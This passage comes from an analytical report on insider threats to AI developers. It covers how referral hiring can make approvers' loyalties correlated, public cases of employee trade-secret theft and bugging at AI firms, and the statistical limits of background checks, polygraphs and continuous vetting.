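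Advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud were 38% more likely to commit fraud over the next three years. To check that this wasn't chance, Dimmock and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations that reassigned advisers to branches at random. The real result was more than seven standard deviations above the simulated average. Dishonest supervisors didn't explain the result either. The effect appeared stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, although the statistical evidence for that was weaker.

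The 38% rise is large in relative terms, but it adds well under one percentage point, because only 1.8% of the advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger.

*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), a later summary for managers, estimated that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through colleagues' influence, for a total of 1.59. The referral-chain formula gives the same total when m is about 0.37. But none of these advisers had recommended one another. They became more alike by working together, so two approvers whom a company hired separately may not stay independent after years as close colleagues. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) also names co-workers among the main factors in financial misconduct, along with the adviser's own characteristics and the firm.

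These results also suggest that r = 0.05 is a pessimistic assumption. At that correlation, having one hostile approver makes the other about 51 times as likely to be hostile, which raises the chance that both are hostile from 1 to about 51 in a million. If it made the other only 38% more likely to be hostile, the chance would rise to about 1.4 in a million. Ordinary influence between colleagues is unlikely to produce a 51-fold increase, but a foreign service that recruits through friendships might, and so might a group of friends who agree that someone else should have the weights.

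Research on chief executives helps to identify which ties are dangerous. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2013), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, found that fraud was more likely, and detection less likely, when a chief executive had appointed more of the other top executives and directors. Ties from a shared former employer, university or club had no significant effect. The CFA Institute (2015), summarising the research, reported that when a company's top four executives all got their posts under the current chief executive, fraud was 20% more likely and detection 12% less likely. Kedia and Prabhala (2010), in *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud*, also linked a chief executive's ties with the board to fraud, and found that the relation depends on where those ties come from.

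Owing someone a job may therefore compromise an employee's judgement more than having gone to the same university as them. The comparison with chief executives is limited, because a chief executive can also end a subordinate's career, and most people who refer a friend have no such power. It applies best to a senior researcher who brings in former students and then manages them.

### The case for hiring people who know one another

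An AI developer wouldn't necessarily be safer if it hired strangers, because it may know nothing about a stranger with a clean record. The people who know things about a candidate that aren't in any file usually belong to her own network, so even an employer that discounts their views because they are correlated shouldn't ignore them. Five referees whose views count as much as those of 1.7 independent referees are still better than one.

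Research on hiring chief executives supports this argument where public information is scarce. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections*, companies in continental Europe, where disclosure rules are looser, did better when they hired a chief executive whom a director already knew. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, where a candidate's record is largely public, such ties gave shareholders no advantage. Frontier AI research increasingly happens in secret, which makes it more like the European case, although these studies measured business results rather than loyalty.

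Colleagues who know each other well are also more likely to notice when one of them changes. Since most known insiders turned after they were hired, this may matter more than anything a referrer said at the start. An old friend can tell that an engineer has become secretive or suddenly has money, while a new colleague would assume she had always been like that. The DIA analyst who reported Montes was right, but the agency investigated and took no action against her. Friends may also explain away the changes they see. Many of Montes's colleagues knew how she felt about Cuba, and apparently none of them thought her views extreme enough to worry about.

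Shared commitment might deter theft as well. Many people join an AI developer because they believe in what it is trying to do, and their friends there believe in it too. Stealing the weights would mean betraying those friends, which may deter someone who might otherwise take a rival's money. An outsider who tries to recruit one of them also runs a greater risk that the employee will tell the others.

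The difficulty is that people can be committed to a cause without being loyal to their employer. Montes took no salary from Cuba and believed that she was doing the right thing, and the Cambridge spies had shared convictions of their own. If a close group of researchers came to believe that their company was building something dangerous, or that everyone should have the weights, their loyalty to one another could make a joint theft easier. (Most people in that position would choose lawful dissent instead.)

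Referral hiring could also reduce the number of hostile employees while making the remaining ones more likely to know each other. Suppose it halves p from 0.001 to 0.0005 and raises r from 0 to 0.05. The chance that any particular researcher is hostile has halved, which helps protect algorithmic insights, since one person can carry those away in her head. But the chance that two approvers are both hostile has risen from 1 to about 25 in a million. To bring it back down to 1 in a million with r at 0.05, referrals would have to cut p about fiftyfold from its original 0.001. The same hiring policy could therefore make insights safer and weights less safe. Nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

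### Remedies and their costs

A developer can use most of what referrers know while limiting how much their mistakes overlap. The easiest way is to have the referrer describe the candidate in writing and then take no part in the decision. The developer should collect that account before the referrer talks to the interviewers, because discussing the candidate can lead them to the same opinion. In a small research team, the referrer may be the best judge of the candidate's technical work, so excluding him from the decision will sometimes lead to a worse hire. The developer can reduce that risk by asking him specific questions about the work and having somebody else decide.

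An assessor from outside the candidate's network adds much more information than another friend does. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have? (1991)* deals with the general problem of how much an additional expert contributes when her errors are correlated with those of the existing experts. With five referees and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, a sixth from the same circle raises the effective number of independent opinions from 1.67 to 1.71. An equally well-informed assessor whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.67, provided the company gives her view the extra weight it deserves. She will usually know the candidate less well, but even an opinion half as precise as a friend's adds 0.5, more than ten times what the sixth friend adds.

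Outside assessors take time and money, and they may need to learn confidential details to judge a candidate's work. They also help only if their errors differ. Investigators who all spent their careers in the same agency may share assumptions about what a spy looks like, as the British vetting officers did.

For two-person control, the system could choose the second approver and exclude anyone who recommended the requester, anyone she recommended and anyone else who came in through the same person. If that cut r from 0.05 to 0.01, the chance of two hostile approvers would fall from 51 to about 11 in a million. It should also reduce careless approvals between friends. But an approver from a distant team may not understand the request, and would then be likely to approve it without proper scrutiny. A small company may also have too few qualified people to follow the rule at night or during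 an emergency. And since colleagues influence one another after they are hired, the company would need to rotate the pairs.

To do any of this, a developer has to keep a record of who vouched for whom. The record would let it limit how many people one employee brings into sensitive teams, which lowers m. If each of a hostile employee's recruits has a 10% chance of being hostile, cutting the number she can bring in from five to two reduces the expected number of hostile employees, including her, from 2 to 1.25. The company could also check whether minor security breaches cluster along referral lines, and after an arrest, investigators could use the record to decide whom to look at first. Finance has a precedent for watching groups this way. As Dimmock and colleagues note, the US industry regulator FINRA imposes extra requirements on firms that employ many people from firms it has disciplined.

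The record could also do harm. With p at 0.001 and r at 0.05, if a developer suspended everyone linked to a hostile insider, about 19 out of every 20 people suspended would be innocent. Employees who expect suspicion to spread along referral lines may stop recommending good people or hesitate to report a friend. A foreign intelligence service that stole the record would also learn who trusts whom inside the company, so the developer should restrict access to it and delete entries once they are no longer needed.

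## Insider cases at AI companies and in espionage records

Only a few insider cases at AI companies have become public. The disclosed details include when the conduct began, what access the person had and how it came to light, but not whether a colleague had recommended the person. The cases are therefore no evidence of whether referrals make insider misconduct more or less likely.

### Linwei Ding at Google

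Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He had moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and then worked for several other Silicon Valley companies, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. How he came to apply to Google isn't public. He worked on the software that runs the company's supercomputing data centres, which gave him legitimate access to confidential information about their chips and software and the AI models that run there.

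The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what Ding did with that access. Prosecutors said that he first uploaded files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, three years after he started work, and continued for almost a year. About three weeks after the first upload, the head of an early-stage company in Beijing emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai, and he did not tell Google about either company.

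Google had many of the usual controls. It restricted the relevant documents to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, ran automated checks for suspicious activity and trained employees to protect secrets. Ding was one of the staff who needed the documents, so the restriction didn't stop him. The logs recorded his uploads, but Google didn't discover the uploads until 19 months after the first.

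Google nearly missed Ding's earlier file transfers. In early December 2023 it noticed him sending more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work and did not plan to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Less than three weeks later he resigned. Google searched his network history only after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

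On three days that December, while Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. The employee, an intern according to Mint, told Google that Ding had asked for the favour. Nothing in the indictment suggests that the intern knew about the files. Such favours between colleagues also weaken two-person control.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that make thousands of them work together, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing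 AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

An economic espionage conviction requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a company in China is not the Chinese government. Chhabria's ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. The indictment's main evidence about the Chinese state comes from later in 2023, including an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and slides that cited national AI policy.

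On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

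Nothing public suggests that a background check would have found a problem when Google hired Ding in 2019. Checks during his employment would have been more likely to find one. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there, and in April 2023 the Beijing company's chief executive told investors that Ding was its chief technology officer. If Google had regularly asked him about outside work and compared his answers with business records, it might have caught him months earlier.

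### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer and permanent US resident, in July 2025. The company hasn't said how it recruited him. He had studied at MIT and Berkeley, spent five years at Meta and been a founding engineer at a start-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a small recording device behind a television in a conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it. The room had no camera, so there was no footage of the device being installed. The company then added a camera, which prosecutors say recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it used AI to identify him. Federal agents arrested him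 on 9 October.

Alfozan faces one charge of illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. His lawyer, William Pernik, stressed this point, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and urged people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality. Prosecutors had pointed to one-way tickets for Alfozan and his family, and Pernik responded that Alfozan had booked his flight to Saudi Arabia in advance.

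In a November filing, prosecutors also accused Alfozan of communicating frequently with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They said investigators had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. NDTV reported allegations that he had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

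That month prosecutors also told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later a prosecutor said that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. The statements don't quite contradict each other, because an engineer may have such material on a computer without having stolen it. Another of his lawyers, David Rizk, predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory".

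Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October but on 24 November ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

If the allegations are true, the recording began no later than September 2026, about 14 months after Alfozan joined OpenAI. A check at hiring could have found ties to Saudi Arabia. His public profile lists him as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, though it is unclear whether he held that role when OpenAI hired him. He has said in a podcast that he hoped to work in Saudi Arabia eventually. Many honest foreign engineers have business contacts at home and hope to return, so neither fact would have been a good reason to reject him.

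### Xuechen Li and xAI

Xuechen Li, the engineer in xAI's lawsuit, joined the company in early 2024 and worked on its chatbot, Grok. In a complaint filed in August 2025, xAI accused him of copying confidential files shortly before he resigned. By then he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The company said it discovered the copying when it reviewed security logs after he left, and that he admitted taking files when it confronted him. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. How xAI recruited him is not public.

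The temporary order did not establish that Li stole anything, and Mint still described the matter as a claim in October 2026. If xAI is right, Li was a self-motivated insider who used the access his job gave him. A check at hiring could hardly have predicted an offer that came more than a year later. xAI had a better chance of noticing something when he sold his shares, but employees sell shares for many ordinary reasons.

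### Recruitment after hiring at Twitter

None of these cases proves that a foreign government recruited someone who already worked at an AI company. The closest proven example comes from Twitter, where Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East but could also look up users' private data. He joined in 2013, and a Saudi official began cultivating him the following year. According to Mint, prosecutors said he passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a Saudi agent, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, after which he appealed.

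### Applicants with false identities

North Korea sends thousands of IT workers to find remote jobs under other people's names, mainly to earn money for the government. American accomplices have received the workers' company laptops at US addresses. In 2025 a judge sentenced one of them, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The Justice Department said her scheme had placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million.

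KnowBe4, a firm that trains other companies' employees in security, hired one of these workers in 2024. It had interviewed him by video four times, checked his references and run a background check, which found nothing wrong because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4's security team grew suspicious when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and the company said he never gained access to its data.

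Most of these workers seem to want only a salary, but some have also taken data. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a scheme in which someone abroad obtained controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Even a worker who applied only for the pay could copy valuable files if his supervisors in North Korea asked for them.

Anthropic has disclosed that people applied to it under false identities, but no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it hired such an applicant. Checks at hiring can reveal more in these cases than in other kinds of insider case. They have to establish that the applicant is the person named in the records, and meeting the applicant in person and examining original documents can do this better than searching a database.

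### What the cases have in common

| Case | Kind of insider | When the conduct began | What a court has established | What a check at hiring could have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Self-motivated, with a job offer from a Chinese start-up soon afterwards | Three years after joining | Theft of trade secrets; both sides are appealing | Nothing known |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Unclear; prosecutors allege contacts with people linked to the Saudi government | By September 2026, about 14 months after joining | Nothing yet | Possibly lawful business ties to Saudi Arabia |
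| Li, xAI | Self-motivated, if the claims are true | Shortly before he resigned | No final finding known | Nothing known |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Recruited after hiring | About a year after joining | Acting as a Saudi agent, among other offences | Nothing known |
| North Korean IT workers, various firms | Planted before hiring, mostly to earn money | At the application | Guilt of several accomplices | A false identity |

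The table lists no careless insiders because companies rarely sue someone for talking too freely at a conference, and prosecutors have little reason to pursue such cases.

All four named employees had real identities and careers. Their employers or prosecutors said the suspected conduct happened after they joined, so these cases mostly support continuous vetting and better monitoring. The sample is too small to estimate how common any kind of insider is.

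No public case appears to involve an employee of a frontier developer taking a frontier model's weights. Ding took designs and documents about infrastructure. OpenAI said in October it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times. xAI's complaint concerned confidential information about Grok, and reports of the complaint don't describe theft of the model's weights.

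Two leaks of model weights that RAND discussed were probably the work of insiders, if that term includes outsiders whom a developer has trusted with access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In 2024 Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak of one of its models on an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the people responsible had probably never gone through the developer's own hiring process.

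### Espionage and insider records

PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security, has collected cases of Americans who have spied since 1947. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 people. Her earlier edition, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), reported that among those who began spying after 1990, two-thirds had volunteered, 80% received no payment, and 37% had no clearance that gave them access to classified information. The other 63% had such a clearance, so they had presumably passed government vetting.

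Herbig's headline figures distinguish volunteers from recruits, but they don't show what share had already decided to spy when they joined, because a volunteer may first offer secrets after 20 years of loyal service. There are a few clear cases of people who sought a government job in order to spy. Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuba before she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American, about $70,000 while he tried to get into the State Department and then the CIA. He lied about these contacts during the CIA's screening, and the FBI arrested him in 2010 before he got a job at either. Government screening can therefore catch a planted applicant, at least one with contacts to hide.

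An employee who becomes a spy after joining can also help place others. John Walker was already in the US Navy when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He later recruited a friend, his son and his brother Arthur, who took a job with a defence contractor at Walker's urging to obtain secrets. The FBI broke up the ring in 1985 after Walker's former wife reported him. If Walker had worked at a company that hired on staff recommendations, he might have got Arthur a job there himself.

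In its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then the government's adviser on protective security, examined about 120 insider cases from public and private organisations. About 6% of the insiders had joined intending to abuse their access, while 76% had acted on their own initiative after joining. The cases include fraud and leaks to journalists as well as spying, so the 6% may not apply to people who want model weights.

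CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected many insider cases at American organisations, mostly in civilian work. In *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), CERT and the US Secret Service studied 49 incidents. Most of the insiders acted after something had gone wrong at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with an employer, which a check at hiring could not have found.

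About 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, but a past arrest is a poor warning sign because arrests are also common in the general population. Robert Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that between 25% and 41% of Americans have been arrested by age 23. An employer that rejected everyone with an arrest would lose many honest applicants and still hire most of the saboteurs.

CERT's researchers also found that many insiders who stole intellectual property did so within 30 days of leaving. xAI's claims against Li fit that pattern. Ding's case fits only partly, because he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned but had begun uploading them 19 months earlier. Monitoring that began when he resigned would have been too late to prevent either.

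### Which cases become public

The databases and the AI cases share a selection problem. A case enters the record only if someone notices the conduct and identifies the person responsible, and the employer then sues, calls the police or tells the press. If a company quietly dismisses a thief, researchers can't count the case. The company may have good reasons to avoid court, since a trial can expose more secrets and alarm investors.

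Clumsy insiders are also more likely to appear in the records than careful ones. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding's case was more blatant than similar cases because Ding openly marketed in China the technology he had allegedly stolen. Google had already accepted his written assurance that he had deleted everything. If he had stayed away from the investor conference, he might have left with the files and never appeared in any dataset.

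This matters most for planted insiders, whose training should make them harder to catch. Suppose they make up 6% of known cases, as in the British study. If insiders who turn later are five times as likely to be caught, planted insiders would make up about 24% of all cases. If they are ten times as likely to be caught, the figure is about 39%. Nobody knows the right multiple, so although the records show that turning after hiring is common, we can't conclude from them that planting is rare.

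Prosecutors also filter the record when they decide which cases to bring and which charges they can prove. Alfozan is charged with illegal recording partly because that charge requires no proof that a foreign state was involved, so readers can infer little from the charge about why he allegedly made the recordings.

National priorities also influence these choices. During Donald Trump's first term, the Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage. A series of its cases against academics of Chinese origin mostly failed. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022 but continued to pursue technology theft linked to China. Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. An employer that used the nationalities of past defendants to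 decide whom to distrust would partly be copying prosecutors' priorities.

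## How much background vetting can detect

Employers vet people by checking records, asking others about them and testing them directly. Some of these checks could find a planted agent, while others could find only a person with a history of petty dishonesty.

| Check | What it looks for | Kinds of insider it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A false name or borrowed documents | Planted, under a false identity |
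| Criminal record | Past convictions | Self-motivated, with earlier offences |
| Credit record | Debts or unexplained money | Open to later recruitment or pressure |
| Employment and education | Invented jobs or degrees | Planted, with an invented history |
| References | Dishonesty, grudges or carelessness that others noticed | Self-motivated or careless |
| Foreign ties | Family, business or official contacts abroad | Planted, or open to later pressure |
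| Interview | Evasive or inconsistent answers | Mostly planted |
| Integrity test | Attitudes to rule-breaking, past dishonesty | Self-motivated or careless |
| Polygraph | Bodily reactions to questions about misconduct | Planted, or already spying |
| Continuous vetting | New arrests, debts or outside interests | Recruited afterwards or self-motivated |

### Checks on records

An identity check has a right answer that several documents should agree on, but people are poor at matching faces to photographs. In 2014, the psychologist David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers and found that they wrongly accepted 14% of photos showing somebody else, no better than students. Catching 86% of impostors is still good by the standards of vetting. An employer also has to establish that a real name belongs to the applicant, which KnowBe4's background check failed to do.

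Checks on degrees and past jobs have definite answers too, since a university either awarded a degree or didn't. But finding a lie on a CV doesn't show why the applicant lied, and most people who invent a qualification probably just want a better job.

Criminal and credit records are accurate about the past but harder to interpret. An intelligence service is unlikely to choose an agent with convictions. Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues found in 2012 that employees with better credit scores got better performance ratings, but that the scores did not predict misconduct at work. Debt may still matter because an intelligence recruiter can exploit it, but the study did not test this.

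### Why rare targets defeat good tests

Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom are hostile insiders, and uses a check that flags 80% of hostile insiders and 5% of everyone else. The check would flag four of the five hostile insiders and about 250 of the other 4,995 staff. Of the roughly 254 people flagged, only about 1.6% would be hostile insiders.

The cause is the base rate, the share of staff who are hostile. If b is the base rate, s the share of hostile people the check catches and f the share of honest people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is hostile is

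s·b / (s·b + f(1 − b))

The same check gives very different results as b changes.

| Hostile people among 5,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 250 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 40 | 248 | 14% |
| 500 | 400 | 225 | 64% |

This is why a check can work well against a common problem, such as exaggerated CVs, and badly against espionage.

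A flag multiplies the odds that an employee is hostile by s/f, which is 16 here, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 16:999. For a flagged employee to be as likely hostile as honest, s/f would have to be about 1,000. At that ratio, a check that caught 80% of hostile people could wrongly flag only four honest employees in the whole company.

Foreign ties do much worse on this measure. Suppose four of the five hostile insiders have close ties abroad, but so do 40% of the honest staff, which is plausible for a company that recruits worldwide. A flag for foreign ties then only doubles the odds, and the company would have to investigate about 2,000 people to find four.

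Passing the check is also weak evidence that someone is honest. Of the 4,746 people who pass, one is hostile, so passing lowers a person's chance of being hostile from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,746. That is an improvement, but nearly all of them were honest to begin with, and the company may now trust the hostile one more.

### When a second check helps

The company could put the 254 flagged people through a second check of the same quality. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, the result is much better. But the same innocent fact, such as a long gap in someone's work history, may trigger both checks. The table shows what happens if the second check simply repeats the first one's finding half the time, or always.

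| Second check | Hostile people still flagged | Honest people still flagged | Share who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Errors independent of the first | 3.2 | 12 | 20% |
| Repeats the first verdict half the time | 3.6 | 131 | 2.7% |
| Always repeats the first verdict | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |

Investigating only people who fail both checks lets more hostile people through than using one check, even if the second check is independent. The company could instead investigate anyone who fails either check. With independent errors, it would catch 4.8 of the five hostile people on average, but it would also flag 487 honest employees.

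Sberbank, a Russian bank, uses the polygraph on job candidates and staff in sensitive roles. In *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, Asonov, Krylov and colleagues (2023) point out that when a case is hard, a second examiner may make the same mistake as the first. A review also takes at least half as long as the original session, which lasts two hours or more. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning model on 2,094 of the bank's screenings and had examiners recheck the cases where it disagreed with the original conclusion. The model found real errors, but it had learned from the examiners' own conclusions, so it would probably miss any mistake they made consistently.

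### References, interviews and integrity tests

Work psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the method is useless and 1 means it is perfect. For 25 years, employers relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lowered many of its figures. Most of the underlying studies had tested people already in the job. Earlier researchers had adjusted those results as though employers had used the same test to weed out weak applicants, which overstated the methods' validity.

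Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, now rank highest, with an estimated validity of 0.42, down from 0.51. The estimate for integrity tests fell from 0.41 to 0.31, and the estimate for unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19. These are averages, and validity varies widely between settings. Sackett and colleagues expect an integrity test to have a validity below 0.05 in about one setting in ten. They did not re-estimate the validity of reference checks, which was 0.26 in the 1998 summary.

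All these figures concern job performance, not betrayal. Researchers usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, so a method that predicted those ratings perfectly would have recommended hiring Ana Montes, whose supervisors thought she was outstanding.

Integrity tests are more relevant to security because they cover attitudes to theft and rule-breaking or past dishonesty. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled studies in 2012 and found a correlation of about 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work. It fell to about 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records or other people instead of employees' own admissions. Someone who conceals dishonesty on the test will probably conceal it in a survey too, and a trained agent will know which answers the employer wants.

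*Lie Detection*, a review in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that people can barely detect lies from nonverbal cues, though they do better when they systematically analyse what someone says. *A Review of The Polygraph* cites research by Bond and DePaulo that found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. If that figure applied equally to liars and honest people, interviewers at our 5,000-person company would suspect about three of the five hostile insiders and about 2,300 honest employees. An interviewer would do better to ask for details of a claimed job and then check them.

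### The polygraph

A polygraph records reactions such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) assessed the research on polygraphs, concentrating on their use to screen staff at the Energy Department's laboratories.

The best-known example in the National Research Council's report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* has 10 spies among 10,000 employees. The hypothetical test has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the council considered better than a real polygraph could achieve. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Setting it to reduce false alarms cuts that number to 39, but eight of the 10 spies then pass. The committee called this an unacceptable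 choice and concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

The committee based even that modest accuracy estimate on 57 studies, all of which involved specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner knows what to ask about. In screening, the examiner has to ask broader questions, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. Sberbank had this difficulty with a question about breaking internal rules, because the bank has hundreds of rule documents, many of them dozens of pages long. An AI researcher who has talked about her work at conferences might react as strongly to a question about leaking secrets as someone who has sold them.

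People can also deliberately alter every reaction that a polygraph measures. The National Research Council worried most about people who pose a serious threat and have the motive and resources to learn how. Montes passed a polygraph in 1994 while spying for Cuba, which had trained her to beat it, and Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two while spying for Moscow.

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) reviewed research on the most common questioning method published since the committee's report. It concluded that the quality of the research had hardly improved and that the report's conclusions still stood. Polygraph supporters claim an accuracy of 90% or more, and individual studies can come close. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, examiners correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and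 15 of 17 innocent ones. But they had first excluded five of the 39 examinations, after noticing that some participants were using countermeasures such as deep breathing. They were also testing for knowledge of a particular crime. That might help a developer investigate a known theft, but at hiring there is no crime to ask about. Even if the same error rates applied to screening, the company with 5,000 staff would wrongly flag nearly 600 people.

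The US Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen people without specific cause in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Other US agencies still use polygraphs in clearance decisions. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent*, a list of federal policies, includes a polygraph directive revised in September 2020.

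### What US clearance officials weigh

When US agencies decide who may see classified information, they apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD-4. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence. Officials weigh what investigators have found under 13 headings:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
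- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

A problem under one heading can be enough for a refusal, but officials are supposed to consider the whole person. They look at how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether it is likely to happen again and whether somebody could use it to pressure the person. Any remaining doubt counts against the candidate. Officials may not refuse someone solely because an examiner judged a polygraph chart deceptive.

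A relative abroad is a concern only if the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or divided loyalty, and officials can weigh a candidate's deep and long-standing ties to the United States against that risk. Failing to disclose a foreign association when required is a concern in itself. Linwei Ding's business interests in China, which he hid from Google, would have raised questions under these rules if anyone had known about them.

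The guidelines acknowledge that "there is no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. It is hard to measure how well those indicators predict betrayal. Agencies turn away the people with the worst indicators, so nobody learns what they would have done with access. Very few of the people agencies accept are ever caught spying, and comparing those few with everyone else would miss the spies who escaped notice.

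The National Research Council looked for a plausible theory of how past conduct such as drug use would predict a different kind of future conduct, such as revealing secrets, and found none. It was discussing polygraphs for job applicants, but the objection applies equally to several of the 13 headings.

Twenty years of consistent vetting guidelines don't show that the decisions made under them were right. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) adopted new guidelines to replace a set first issued in 1997. The department said the two sets did not differ substantively and expected them to lead to the same decisions.

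The rule against lying to investigators probably has the best justification, because it concerns honesty about secrets, which is close to what the job requires. The guidelines say only that such lying "may be predictive" of a person's ability to protect information. Officials still have to act on what they find, and Montes kept her clearance after admitting she had falsified a job application.

### Continuous vetting

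US officials used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. They now also run automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. The Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared staff in these checks by October 2021.

Automated checks mainly help by finding problems sooner. If a problem arose at a random point between two reinvestigations, officials on the old schedule would discover it after an average of two and a half years for a Top Secret clearance and five years for a Secret one. An automated check can find it soon after it enters a database. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the programme, has said that the checks let it learn of problems years earlier. An employer who hears early about an employee's debts can offer help or restrict her access before anyone tries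 to exploit the debts.

However, the number of alerts the programme produces is a poor measure of how many hostile insiders it finds, because an alert usually concerns something like an arrest or a debt. Copying files creates no entry in a police or credit database until someone discovers the copying. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician with a Top Secret clearance, began posting classified documents online in 2022, after the Defense Department had completed that enrolment. The useful evidence was on his unit's computers and among his colleagues, who had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. An Air Force investigation found that some of them had failed to report it properly.

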